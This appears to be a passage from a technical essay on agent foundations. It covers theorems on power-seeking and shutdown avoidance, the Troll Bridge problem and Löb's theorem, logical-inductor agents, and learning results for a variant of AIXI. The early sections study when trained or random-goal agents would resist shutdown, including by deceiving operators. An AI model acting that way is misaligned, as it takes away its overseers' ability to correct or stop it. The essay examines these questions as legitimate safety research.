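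These biases can be small. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the four outcomes have independent, uniformly random values between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which is less often extreme than a single value, so the agent prefers the coin toss about 29% of the time and each of the sure outcomes about 35% of the time.

Gallow's third bias matches the corridor example, where staying on offers a further choice. But this bias doesn't imply that agents would disempower humanity to keep their options open. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humanity might remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. The second bias is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve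 their goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and Thorstad with new theorems. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time, and lets them assign any values to final outcomes. He assumes that these values are random in a way that favours no outcome over any other. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones. An agent with random values is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, and is practically certain to choose it if doing so expands its range of possibilities in every direction.

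The simplest definition changes the corridor example if the agent can still shut itself down after entering the corridor. Then staying on offers everything that immediate shutdown does, and more. A designer who gives A the highest reward still gets an agent that ends up shut down, but the agent has no reason to shut down immediately because it cares only about the long run. If operators need it to stop at once, rewarding the right final outcome is no longer enough.

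But Tarsney also proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents prefer. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving equal chances of the other two. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. The table gives the probability of getting an outcome the agent likes.

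| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to 3/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that likes two of the three outcomes | 1 | 4/5 |
| Agent that likes only one | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An easily pleased agent wants the power to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants the power to promote the one good outcome. Predicting which position a random agent is more likely to choose requires knowing how common each type is.

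The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent in Tarsney's framework would want that, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much to get it. His results therefore matter most to people who think a future AI could realistically take over the world. If even the strongest systems will have to coexist with rivals, the results predict much less. Tarsney also points out that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza together and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. He also offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random.

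*The Veto Variable* (2026), a more recent paper, tries to do without random goals. It treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to the agent, and derives the direction of the resulting incentive from premises about the agent's persistence. This avoids the dispute over how likely each goal is. The premises must still exclude the agent that ranks A highest, because that agent loses nothing by being shut down. The paper also concedes that we can't make a prediction from an incentive's direction without knowing its size.

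The corridor example shows why the size of the gain matters. Suppose avoiding shutdown reduces the agent's reward by 1.5 units, perhaps because it has to deceive its operators for as long as it runs. If A is worth 2, the best alternative is worth 3, and the gain of 1 doesn't make up for the loss. Only the two assignments in which A is worth 1 still favour staying on, so the count drops from four in six to two in six.

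### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and Tadepalli largely removed the original theorems' assumption of optimality, which had drawn the common objection that real systems are never optimal. Their later theorems apply to decision procedures that are *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing the goal can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another. Suppose a careless agent picks its best outcome 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. It stays on with probability 85% when B or C is best and 30% when A is best. Averaged over the six assignments, the probability is again 2/3. Even an agent that always picks its *worst* outcome avoids shutdown in four of the six cases.

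This makes the theorems much more general, but it also shows how little they depend on intelligence. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side and the assumption that goals are equally likely to favour any of them. To connect this to real training, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different reward settings would give a trained system correspondingly different goals. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they proved and needs a separate argument.

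In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assume that training gives an agent some goal that fits the rewards it received, and that the agent later faces a choice about shutdown in a new situation. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown. This is the best answer to designer neutrality because it allows for a designer who chose the rewards carefully, but whose choice settles the agent's goal only in the situations that training tested.

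How much this matters depends on what training covered. If the agent never encountered A, B or C, all six assignments fit its training, and four of them favour staying on. If training reliably taught it to prefer A to B but never involved C, three assignments remain, and only the one that ranks C highest favours staying on. If training taught it to prefer A to both, none of the remaining assignments favours staying on. These fractions are probabilities only if the remaining goals are equally likely, which is the original assumption applied to fewer goals. Training methods may well favour some of the remaining goals, such as simpler ones or ones close to what the designer intended.

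Turner now criticizes his own first paper more harshly than many of its opponents do. He has written that a critic was "very right" to call thinking about optimal policies misguided, and that ignoring this criticism made his work much less useful. He also thinks the paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent tries to get, since training may produce an agent that pursues something else. He still considers the theorems informative about systems that plan towards goals of their own, and believes the 2022 paper has some chance of applying to realistic agents.

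One defence of optimal policies is that researchers have proved that some training algorithms eventually reach them. This is a reason to study where training leads in the limit, but developers stop training long before that. Behaviour in the limit can be a poor guide to behaviour on the way there, as with the agent that chooses between five and ten dollars.

### What would count against a named design

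A theorem counts against a particular design only if it covers the goals that design is likely to have, rather than "most reward functions". Let $p$ be the probability that a designer's method produces an agent that ranks A highest. In the original example, where resisting carries no penalty and the agent acts optimally, the agent avoids shutdown with probability $1-p$. If $p$ is 0.95, this probability is 5%, no matter how many other assignments would have favoured staying on. A proof that a stated training method can't achieve a $p$ above 0.5 would be serious evidence against that method. None of the theorems here proves such a limit for a realistic method.

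The theorem would also have to describe outcomes as the agent distinguishes them, so that adding a Dreamland or painting some walls can't change the result. It would need to compare what the agent gains by staying on with what it loses by resisting. To support the claim that the design is dangerous, and not just hard to switch off, it would also have to show that the outcomes the agent prefers are bad for people.

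Some of this is easy with AIXI, because its definition specifies what it maximises. Suppose AIXI has learned that being switched off means a reward of zero at every later step. If all its other rewards lie between 0 and 1, no outcome is worse than shutdown, so AIXI will avoid it whenever it expects any reward from continuing. If they lie between −1 and 0, shutdown is at least as good as any alternative, so AIXI will never give up reward to prevent it. Both conclusions follow from the rewards its designer chose and don't depend on how many other reward functions would have favoured staying on.

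## Does the faulty step of reasoning survive a change of design?

AIXI's definition is fixed, so a critic can check an argument against it line by line. Many other designs change while people argue about them, so the critic has to check whether each new version still takes the step that caused the failure. Troll Bridge is a good example because researchers have tried it on agents that rely on proof, agents that weigh probabilities, agents that explore at random and ordinary reinforcement learners.

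An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll underneath. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic, the troll blows up the bridge. A safe crossing is worth +10, an explosion −10, and staying put 0. Sam Eisenstat found the underlying result, and Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, explained it in *Troll Bridge* (2019).

### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that takes five dollars instead of ten because of a *spurious proof*, a valid proof that makes an action look bad only because the agent won't take it. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". A proof of $P$ would make the agent take the five and never the ten, so $P$ would be true. The agent can prove, about itself, that if $P$ is provable then $P$ is true.

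Löb's theorem does the rest. With $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable", it says

$$\Box(\Box P \to P) \to \Box P$$

A system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$ itself. This is surprising, because it seems harmless for a system to prove that its own proofs are correct. But it follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true". Add "$P$ is false" as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can prove that PA does not prove $P$, which is equivalent to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent, which is possible only if PA proves $P$.

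The proof is correct, so thinking for longer doesn't help the agent. The usual remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which the agent immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. The spurious proof relied on the agent being able to prove that it wouldn't take the ten, but under the chicken rule, proving this would make it take the ten. If the agent's logic is consistent, it never triggers the rule, although it can't prove that it won't.

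Some agents have the rule built in. *Musings on Exploration* (2018), by a researcher who posts as Diffractor, describes how this works. Suppose an agent takes the action with the best payoff it can prove. If it proved that it wouldn't take the ten, it could also prove any statement that begins "if I take the ten", including "if I take the ten, I get the highest possible payoff", so it would take the ten.

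### Why an agent that relies on proof refuses to cross

In the first version of Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge under the agent only if PA is inconsistent. Hardly anyone thinks it is, so anything that crosses should get +10, even a rolling ball. The agent reasons in PA and compares the best payoffs it can prove, staying put if it finds no reason to cross. Let $B$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can then reason as follows:

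1. Suppose PA proves $B$.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. Its code lets it cross only if PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing, +10 or 0.
4. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross. But PA can also verify what the agent's search found, so it proves that the agent does cross.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
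6. So if PA proves $B$, then $B$ is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $B$.

The agent finds this proof and stays, because staying is certain to yield 0. Stuart Armstrong noticed a possible gap in Demski's wording, which applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, since the theorem doesn't generally work under an extra assumption. The order above avoids the gap because the proof no longer relies on the assumption in step 2 by the time it reaches step 7.

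Demski accepts the agent's refusal to cross, since an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that this bridge is safe without proving that PA is consistent. He objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge *would* explode. Eisenstat's original version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no troll, but it identifies the suspicious step. Step 3 reasons backwards, from the action to the search that must have caused it. This is valid logic, but people who ask what would happen if they did something normally hold the past fixed and consider only what the action would cause.

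Eisenstat was attacking a proposal by Scott Garrabrant, Demski's co-author. Garrabrant had suggested, roughly, that B would really follow from A if B has a short proof from A and the opposite of B has only much longer ones. The argument that crossing leads to disaster is short, so this test would count the disaster as a genuine consequence of crossing.

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* thought the agent was sane. They argued that it would cross only if it had proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it is right to expect an explosion if it crosses. Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger, and that a weak player would bungle the moves that follow. So the player decides against it. Demski later conceded that this reasoning can be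 sensible for someone with separate evidence of playing badly that day. It is circular if the only reason to think the sacrifice is bad is that making it would show the player to be weak. He wasn't sure that the proof-based agent reasons in a circle like this, and suggested testing the argument on an agent that can take calculated risks.

### An agent that can weigh the risk

Demski's second agent assigns probabilities. It gives probability 1 to anything it can prove and 0 to anything it can disprove, and it follows three rules:

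- If the probability that it will cross is 0, it crosses.
- If the probability that it will stay is 0, it stays.
- Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they are equal.

The first two rules are the chicken rule again. Without them, the agent might have to calculate what to expect from an action that has probability 0, which means dividing zero by zero. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

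Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and that it crosses anyway. The third rule can't have led it to cross, since −10 is less than 0, so it must have used the first rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent does get −10. Once again a proof of $B$ would make $B$ true, so by Löb's theorem $B$ is provable, and the agent stays.

The agent would refuse to cross even if an explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. With a loss that small, crossing is worthwhile even for an agent that thinks an explosion 99.9999% likely, because a one-in-a-million chance of winning 10 is worth 0.00001, ten times the possible loss. But the proof raises the probability of an explosion to exactly 1, leaving no chance of success to weigh. Moving from proof to probability removed the original obstacle in the tiling problem, but it doesn't help here because this agent still becomes certain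 of whatever it proves.

Limiting an agent's computing power doesn't necessarily remove the faulty step either. One commenter argued that a realistic agent might never find the proof, and that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to a system that can prove only finitely many things. Demski pointed to Andrew Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) obtains that version from weaker assumptions. It considers a program that cooperates if it can find a proof, of length at most $k$, that its opponent will cooperate. If $k$ is large enough, two copies of this program both find such a proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Demski grants that a limited search might still miss the particular proof that Troll Bridge requires.

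Weaker forms of belief are more promising. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), three standard conditions lead to Löb's theorem once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The agent believes every theorem, it believes whatever follows from its beliefs, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. If "believes" means "considers at least 95% likely", the second condition fails, because two premises that are each 95% likely guarantee only that the conclusion is at least 90% likely. Demski reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails for this kind of belief. This doesn't help the agent with three rules, because that agent becomes completely certain of anything it proves.

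### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

This agent follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT), so it judges an action by what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. A well-known objection to EDT is the *Smoking Lesion* problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a genetic lesion tends to cause both. Suppose 80% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. A simple follower of EDT who would enjoy smoking expects an 80% chance of cancer if they smoke and a 10% chance if they don't, so they don't smoke. A follower of *causal decision theory* (CDT) who would enjoy smoking considers only what the action causes, so they smoke.

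In Troll Bridge, inconsistent logic takes the place of the lesion, because it would make the agent cross and also make the troll blow up the bridge. Demski thinks the proof-based agent makes the same kind of mistake, because it too treats its own action as news and works out what follows from it.

The smoker in Smoking Lesion gets the bad news from statistics about other people. The agent in Troll Bridge needs no record of inconsistent agents being blown up, because it becomes certain by proving something about itself. Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion" because he finds the older problem unsatisfactory. He has often defended EDT against objections of this kind, but says that his defences don't work against Troll Bridge. Someone who has answered Smoking Lesion therefore still has to answer Troll Bridge.

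### Agents that explore

It seems the agent could cross a few times and see that nothing happens, and designers can force it to do so by making it act at random now and then. Demski considers such exploration a relative of the chicken rule. An agent can take an action when it has proved that it won't, when it gives the action probability 0, when it gives it a probability below some small $\varepsilon$, or at random with probability $\varepsilon$. All these rules stop the agent from permanently ruling out an action, but they can also make it cross for a reason other than expecting to benefit. In the version of the problem for an exploring agent, the troll therefore blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore, or when PA is inconsistent.

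Suppose the agent explores in 1% of rounds, and in those rounds tosses a coin to decide whether to cross. It would earn an average of 9.85 per round if it crossed in all the other rounds, and lose an average of 0.05 if it stayed put in all of them.

Suppose the agent crosses even though it can prove that crossing in the present round yields −10. It knew that staying was better, so it was either exploring or following the zero-probability rule, which can apply only if PA is inconsistent. In both cases the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies as before, and the agent stays except when it explores. The argument doesn't depend on earlier rounds, so a long record of safe crossings makes no difference.

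### Logical inductors and the price of a proof

Demski admits that updating on proofs as if they were ordinary evidence is a poor way to handle uncertainty about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a better one. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps improving these probabilities. It works like a market in which traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays a dollar if the statement is true, so its price serves as a probability. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

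Agents that use such a market have their own version of the five-and-ten problem. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant imagines a trader who owns most of the money and bets that taking the ten would turn out badly. The agent believes the price and takes the five. Because the bet was conditional on taking the ten, the trader gets a refund and can make the same bet in the next round. If the agent explores, it sometimes takes the ten, and the trader loses the bet.

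One commenter replied that this is a problem with the approximation, not the ideal, because an agent that can settle every question of provability doesn't need the chicken rule. A second commenter added that logical inductors handle this version of five-and-ten correctly if they obey the basic rules of logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved.

Demski says that in Troll Bridge, an exploring agent of this type might cross safely for a long time and then stop crossing once it finds the proof, but he doesn't give the argument. Diffractor had examined the question in 2018, using a troll that reacts only to exploration and payoffs of 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. The outcome depended on how the market limits traders' budgets.

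The change that fixes the five-and-ten problem includes making prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, and that jump probably leads the agent to refuse to cross. The original algorithm doesn't make prices jump, but it has a loophole with a similar effect. It scales down any bet that a trader might be unable to cover. A bet on a proven statement can't lose, so the algorithm never scales it down. Some trader can therefore buy so many shares in "crossing leads to an explosion" that everyone else's bets hardly matter. The agent then believes the proof and stays, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

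Diffractor closed the loophole by limiting how many shares a trader can buy at once, based on its remaining wealth. The modified market also starts with a rich trader, the *enforcer*, who buys shares in a successful crossing whenever they cost less than 51 cents. This keeps the expected payoff of crossing above 0.505, slightly better than staying. Other traders can try to push the price below 51 cents only by selling the enforcer shares that almost always pay a dollar. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds, the enforcer pays at most 51 cents for shares worth about 99 cents on average, so the sellers should run out of money first.

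In the modified market, the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent believes that crossing is bad" fails. A proof might appear without moving the price far enough, and the agent would still cross because it expected to gain. A proof of an explosion would then no longer lead to one. Löb's theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the proof never appears.

Diffractor did not prove every step. The argument needs a result like *gambler's ruin*, which says that a gambler who keeps playing at unfavourable odds eventually goes broke. If the enforcer starts with enough money, its opponents must be very unlikely ever to become as rich as it is. Diffractor was extremely confident of this but had no proof. Diffractor also treated the agent's pseudorandom exploration as truly random, and assumed that news of explosions doesn't reach the market sooner than news of safe crossings. Some traders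 can exploit the modified market, so it isn't strictly a logical inductor, although Diffractor says all the good properties proved in the original paper still hold. Diffractor also called the enforcer a hack designed for this one problem.

Even so, the result undermines any claim that every agent that learns about logic from a market fails Troll Bridge. Two markets with the same proven strengths seem to produce opposite results, and they differ in the budget rule and the enforcer that Diffractor added to get the agent across the bridge.

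### Why an ordinary reinforcement learner is different

A reinforcement learner learns from rewards which actions work well, and a typical one doesn't reason about proofs. But it does explore, so the troll can still blow up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to explore.

Suppose two such learners face this troll. One initially expects +1 from crossing, so it crosses on its first ordinary round, gets +10 and keeps crossing. The other expects −1, so it crosses only when exploring, gets −10 each time and becomes more convinced that the bridge is dangerous. The second learner's experience is unfortunate, but its conclusion is reasonable given its evidence.

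Demski therefore doesn't count this as a real instance of Troll Bridge, in which the agent becomes certain of disaster *whatever* it believed at first. The argument fails at the same step as in Diffractor's market, because a proof doesn't change what the learner expects.

This conclusion covers the learning algorithm, but not necessarily everything it can produce. In the comments on *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski writes that a very capable system trained by reinforcement probably reasons logically inside, even if nobody can see this in the training algorithm. He finds it quite plausible that this reasoning would cope well with Troll Bridge, because training would eventually discard ways of thinking that fail, but that researchers would not learn from the algorithm what the correct reasoning is.

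### When a new troll is a fair test

The troll's rule has changed almost as often as the agent's design. Armstrong pointed out that even the first argument fails if the agent's code tells it to cross, rather than stay, when its search is inconclusive. Demski responded by having the troll blow up the bridge in that case too. He thought this restored the argument, although he hadn't checked the new proof in detail. For each decision theory, he generally chooses a "bad reason" for crossing that the theory's own supporters would agree is bad.

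In *Musings on Exploration*, Diffractor argues that someone can design a troll to punish almost any method of exploring, including methods that exaggerate the value of untried actions or add a bonus for gaining information. Even humans might learn to avoid a bridge that exploded whenever they felt like trying something unusual. Trying actions at random is how a learner finds out what causes what, so Diffractor thinks it is unfair to demand good results in an environment that punishes doing so.

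*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" problem, in which a powerful being destroys every agent that uses a certain decision theory. One can pose this problem for any decision theory, so the mere existence of a problem that defeats a design is not evidence against it.

Demski's trolls are a better test than the mind police if they meet two conditions. Something that crosses the bridge without reasoning, such as a rolling ball, should be safe. The agent itself should also be safe if it crosses simply because it expects to benefit. When both conditions hold, the agent loses because of how it reasons. The mind police fail the second condition because they destroy the agent whatever it does.

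One commenter suggested a troll that fails the first test. It would count crossing as unreasonable whenever crossing is provably bad. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if anything crosses while PA proves $B$, the statement that crossing yields −10. Under this rule, a proof of $B$ would make $B$ true, so by Löb's theorem PA does prove $B$. The troll would therefore also blow up the bridge if the rolling ball crossed. The argument doesn't use the agent's code, so it can't reveal a flaw in the agent. Demski objected that such a troll assumes proofs are the right way to judge actions.

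Demski rejects another troll for a similar reason, writing that "You're just messing with these agents." This troll would punish a reinforcement learner for crossing without a record of successful crossings, so no learner could ever build one up.

Two agents that fail a fair problem share a flaw only if both fail because of the same argument. When Demski adds random exploration to the zero-probability rule, the argument works in the same way for agents that believe proofs, so the new troll exposes the old flaw. A plain reinforcement learner can fail against the same troll, but only because of its starting expectations, so Diffractor's complaint is justified for plain learners. It is much less convincing for an agent that has crossed the bridge safely a thousand times and stops because of a proof about itself.

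Forced exploration may still be a bad idea even if the troll is an unfair argument against it. Diffractor thinks so, because an agent that keeps trying every available action will eventually try launching a nuclear arsenal.

Some supporters of proof-based agents objected to Demski on different grounds, saying that it makes perfect sense for such an agent to think its action controls whether PA is consistent. If they are right, the agent's reason for staying is good, and the problem doesn't reveal a flaw in the agent. Demski agrees that the case against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on this point.

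### Demski's 2021 proposal

Agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid falling for spurious proofs, but agents that have it refuse to cross the bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers letting agents treat proofs more loosely, which is roughly what Diffractor's market does, but finds this "worryingly unprincipled". Believing proofs promptly is normally an improvement, since a trader who ignores one gives up a sure profit, so it would be strange to make an exception only for the troll bridge problem.

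Demski would rather reject the next step of the argument, from what the agent believes to what it does. His agent would keep two estimates for each action. For crossing, the *conditional* estimate is what the agent expects on learning that it has crossed, and the *counterfactual* estimate is what it thinks would happen if it were to cross. The agent acts on the counterfactual estimate. Demski argues that the two estimates must agree in practice, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. But he doesn't think they have to agree in every hypothetical situation.

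Suppose both estimates for crossing are +10, and the agent considers what would happen if PA proved that crossing yields −10. Its conditional estimate would drop to −10, but its counterfactual estimate could stay at +10, because the agent would have learned it from crossing similar bridges. The agent would then still cross for an ordinary reason, and the troll would leave it alone. A proof that crossing yields −10 therefore wouldn't make crossing yield −10, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and no such proof turns up. Without that proof, the two estimates never actually differ.

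| Design | Does a proof settle its beliefs? | Do those beliefs decide its action? | Does it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-based agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probabilistic agent with chicken rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diffractor's modified market | Not always | Yes | Apparently |
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | No | Yes | Depends on its starting expectations |
| Demski's proposal | Yes | No | Yes, if someone can build it |

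A critic could invent a troll that reacts to any difference between the two estimates. Demski replies that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't follow EDT, and since followers of EDT don't cross either, nobody could cross. The larger difficulty is that he had not built such an agent. He needs a way to learn counterfactual estimates that makes them agree with the conditional ones without letting proofs determine them, and he offered only some possible approaches.

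A more recent design relies on the kind of backward inference that Eisenstat criticised. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent that considers an action its policy never takes concludes that it must be in a universe other than the real one. This inference can help two such agents cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. It also resembles the reasoning of the agent in Troll Bridge, which thinks crossing would show its logic to be broken. But Troll Bridge would count against this design only if a proof could also settle what the agent believes about that other universe and that belief then determined its choice.

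## Does the agent ever reach the conditions under which it fails?

Some agents stay off the bridge in Troll Bridge because of their own reasoning, so anyone who ran one of them would see it fail. Other counterexamples show only that a design fails after a particular sequence of events, and the agent may never cause that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter encountered this difference when they studied a variant of AIXI that other researchers had assumed without proof would fail.

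### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI predicts only its *percepts* (its observations and rewards) and takes its own actions as given. This is the assumption behind the anvil problem. The most direct way to drop it is to treat actions and percepts as one sequence and use the universal prior to predict all of it. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent *joint AIXI*.

Suppose joint AIXI has the history $h$ behind it and is considering the action $a$. It works out the probability of a percept $e$ by averaging over its hypotheses $\nu_i$:

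$$P(e \mid ha) = \sum_i w_i(ha)\,\nu_i(e \mid ha), \qquad w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the prior weight of hypothesis $i$, and $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it assigns to the whole history, including the agent's past actions and the one the agent is now considering. A hypothesis therefore gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, whereas in AIXI only percepts change the weights.

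For example, suppose two hypotheses have equal weight, and the agent goes left with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. As soon as joint AIXI considers going left, it gives the first hypothesis 90% of the weight, whereas AIXI would leave both at 50%. Joint AIXI treats its own choices as evidence about the world, as followers of evidential decision theory do.

There was reason to expect trouble because nobody could guarantee that joint AIXI would learn. Solomonoff proved that if a computable process generates a sequence, perhaps with some randomness, the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. But joint AIXI's sequence includes its own actions, which come from a calculation that no program can carry out in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

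### A world that echoes the last action

Wyeth and Hutter tested joint AIXI on what may be the simplest environment. The agent can output 0 or 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward equals the action it just took, so the best policy is to output 1 every time.

They took their main tool from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, who had studied sequences such as 00 11 11 00, where every second bit repeats the one before it and the other bits are arbitrary. "Any child will quickly learn the pattern," they wrote. They had a practical reason to care. In image classification, the labels may follow a simple rule even if no computable process describes which images turn up. Yet they proved that the universal predictor $M$ can fail to learn the repetition. There is an infinite sequence $\omega$ with $\omega_{2n} = \omega_{2n-1}$ for every $n$, but

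$$\liminf_{n\to\infty} M(\omega_{2n} \mid \omega_1 \dots \omega_{2n-1}) < 1$$

There is some fixed number below 1, perhaps 0.9, such that however long the pattern has held, $M$ will at some later point again give the correct repeat a probability below that number.

If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, this sequence is a history of the echo world. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that there is an infinite sequence of actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for which

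$$\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(e_i = a_i \mid h_i a_i) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $h_i$ is the history before step $i$. The product is the probability that joint AIXI's predictions give to the whole run of correct rewards, and infinitely many factors below 0.9 push it to zero. AIXI, which takes the actions as given, keeps the corresponding product above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are.

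The probabilities that $M$ gives to 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, because some programs stop or get stuck without printing another bit. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret this shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, point out that in the case of the repeated bits, the shortfall is the part that fails to vanish. So joint AIXI would keep giving some probability to the world being about to end, rather than come to believe that outputting 1 earns 0.

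Suppose that after outputting 1, the agent assigns probability 0.60 to the right reward, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.39 to the end of the world. That is a bad forecast, but the agent may still act well. If it assigns the same probability to the world ending after outputting 0, outputting 1 is still the better choice.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the failure may depend on how $M$ is defined. They think it occurs under some definitions but not others, even though these definitions agree up to a constant factor.

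### Two small changes that remove the failure

The simplest repair is to divide the probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(b \mid x)}{M(0 \mid x) + M(1 \mid x)}$$

In the example, the right reward's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.60/0.61, or about 0.98. Lattimore and colleagues were surprised to find that this step, called *normalisation*, decides whether the predictor learns. Researchers had mostly regarded it as a matter of taste. Lattimore and colleagues proved that $\hat M$ eventually predicts every bit that a computable rule fixes, even if the remaining bits follow no rule.

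Wyeth and Hutter apply this to agents. Let the environment be deterministic and computable, and suppose that it never stops sending percepts. Then for *every* sequence of actions, normalised joint AIXI's predictions satisfy

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \hat P(e_t \mid h_t a_t) = 1$$

It comes to predict the next percept almost perfectly, no matter who chooses the actions or why. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the same holds for environments that involve chance, but this is still an open problem.

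The proof considers the programs that print the history correctly and then break the rule. Because the rule is computable, one can detect the first mistake in a program's output and cut the output off there. Each of these programs then counts as one that prints a single finite string and stops, and such programs make up a vanishing share of the total weight as the history grows. The wrong bit's probability therefore goes to zero, and after normalisation the right bit's probability goes to one. Lattimore and colleagues took the claim about the vanishing share from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a published proof 15 years later and found none. Their paper proves the result by a different method for any pattern that a program can check.

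They also found that the learning can be very slow. For some sequences of repeated bits, the errors shrink to zero but their sum is infinite. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave like this. The chance that the pattern survives the first $N$ steps is then

$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdots \tfrac{N}{N+1} = \tfrac{1}{N+1}$$

A predictor with these errors assigns a probability close to 1 to the pattern holding at the next step, but probability 1 to it breaking eventually. This would hardly affect an agent that plans a few steps ahead, but it might affect one that gives weight to the distant future. Such sequences are extremely rare, since every computable random process has probability zero of producing one.

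Another repair keeps $M$ but changes how the agent weighs its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter define a variant of joint AIXI in which every hypothesis still covers both actions and percepts, but only its predictions of percepts affect its weight. They show that this agent's predictions are at least as good as AIXI's, up to a constant factor. It therefore learns the echo world for any sequence of actions. So joint AIXI's failure comes from the missing probability combined with the way actions shift the weights, and removing either one prevents it.

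### The histories that the agent itself produces

Both of Wyeth and Hutter's main theorems concern a predictor that watches a sequence of actions. The favourable theorem holds for every sequence, including whichever one the agent chooses. The unfavourable theorem, which assumes that an adversary picks the actions, establishes only that a bad sequence exists. Wyeth and Hutter stress that joint AIXI "may never produce these adversarial action sequences", and they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

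The bad sequences may be hard to reach. None of them is computable, because computable actions would make the whole history of the echo world computable, and Solomonoff's theorem would then apply. If joint AIXI settled into outputting 1 every time, which is the best policy, it would learn the echo. It would also learn the echo with probability 1 if an attacker chose every action using an ordinary computer and a pair of dice.

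Joint AIXI, however, is not an ordinary computer. Lattimore and colleagues used $M$'s own predictions to choose the arbitrary bits in their bad sequence, as Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*. Joint AIXI also uses $M$'s predictions to choose its actions. It does so to earn reward, not to make those predictions fail, but nobody has proved that its actions never produce a bad sequence.

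An *on-policy* theorem, covering only the histories that joint AIXI produces by its own choices, would settle this. Wyeth and Hutter would like a proof that joint AIXI's predictions converge quickly on those histories in every environment that AIXI considers, which would match what researchers know about AIXI. With such a proof, the adversary's sequence would no longer be an objection to the agent, although it would still matter to anyone who wanted to use $M$ to classify images chosen by other people. A proof that joint AIXI's own actions stop it from learning some simple environment would be a real counterexample to the design.

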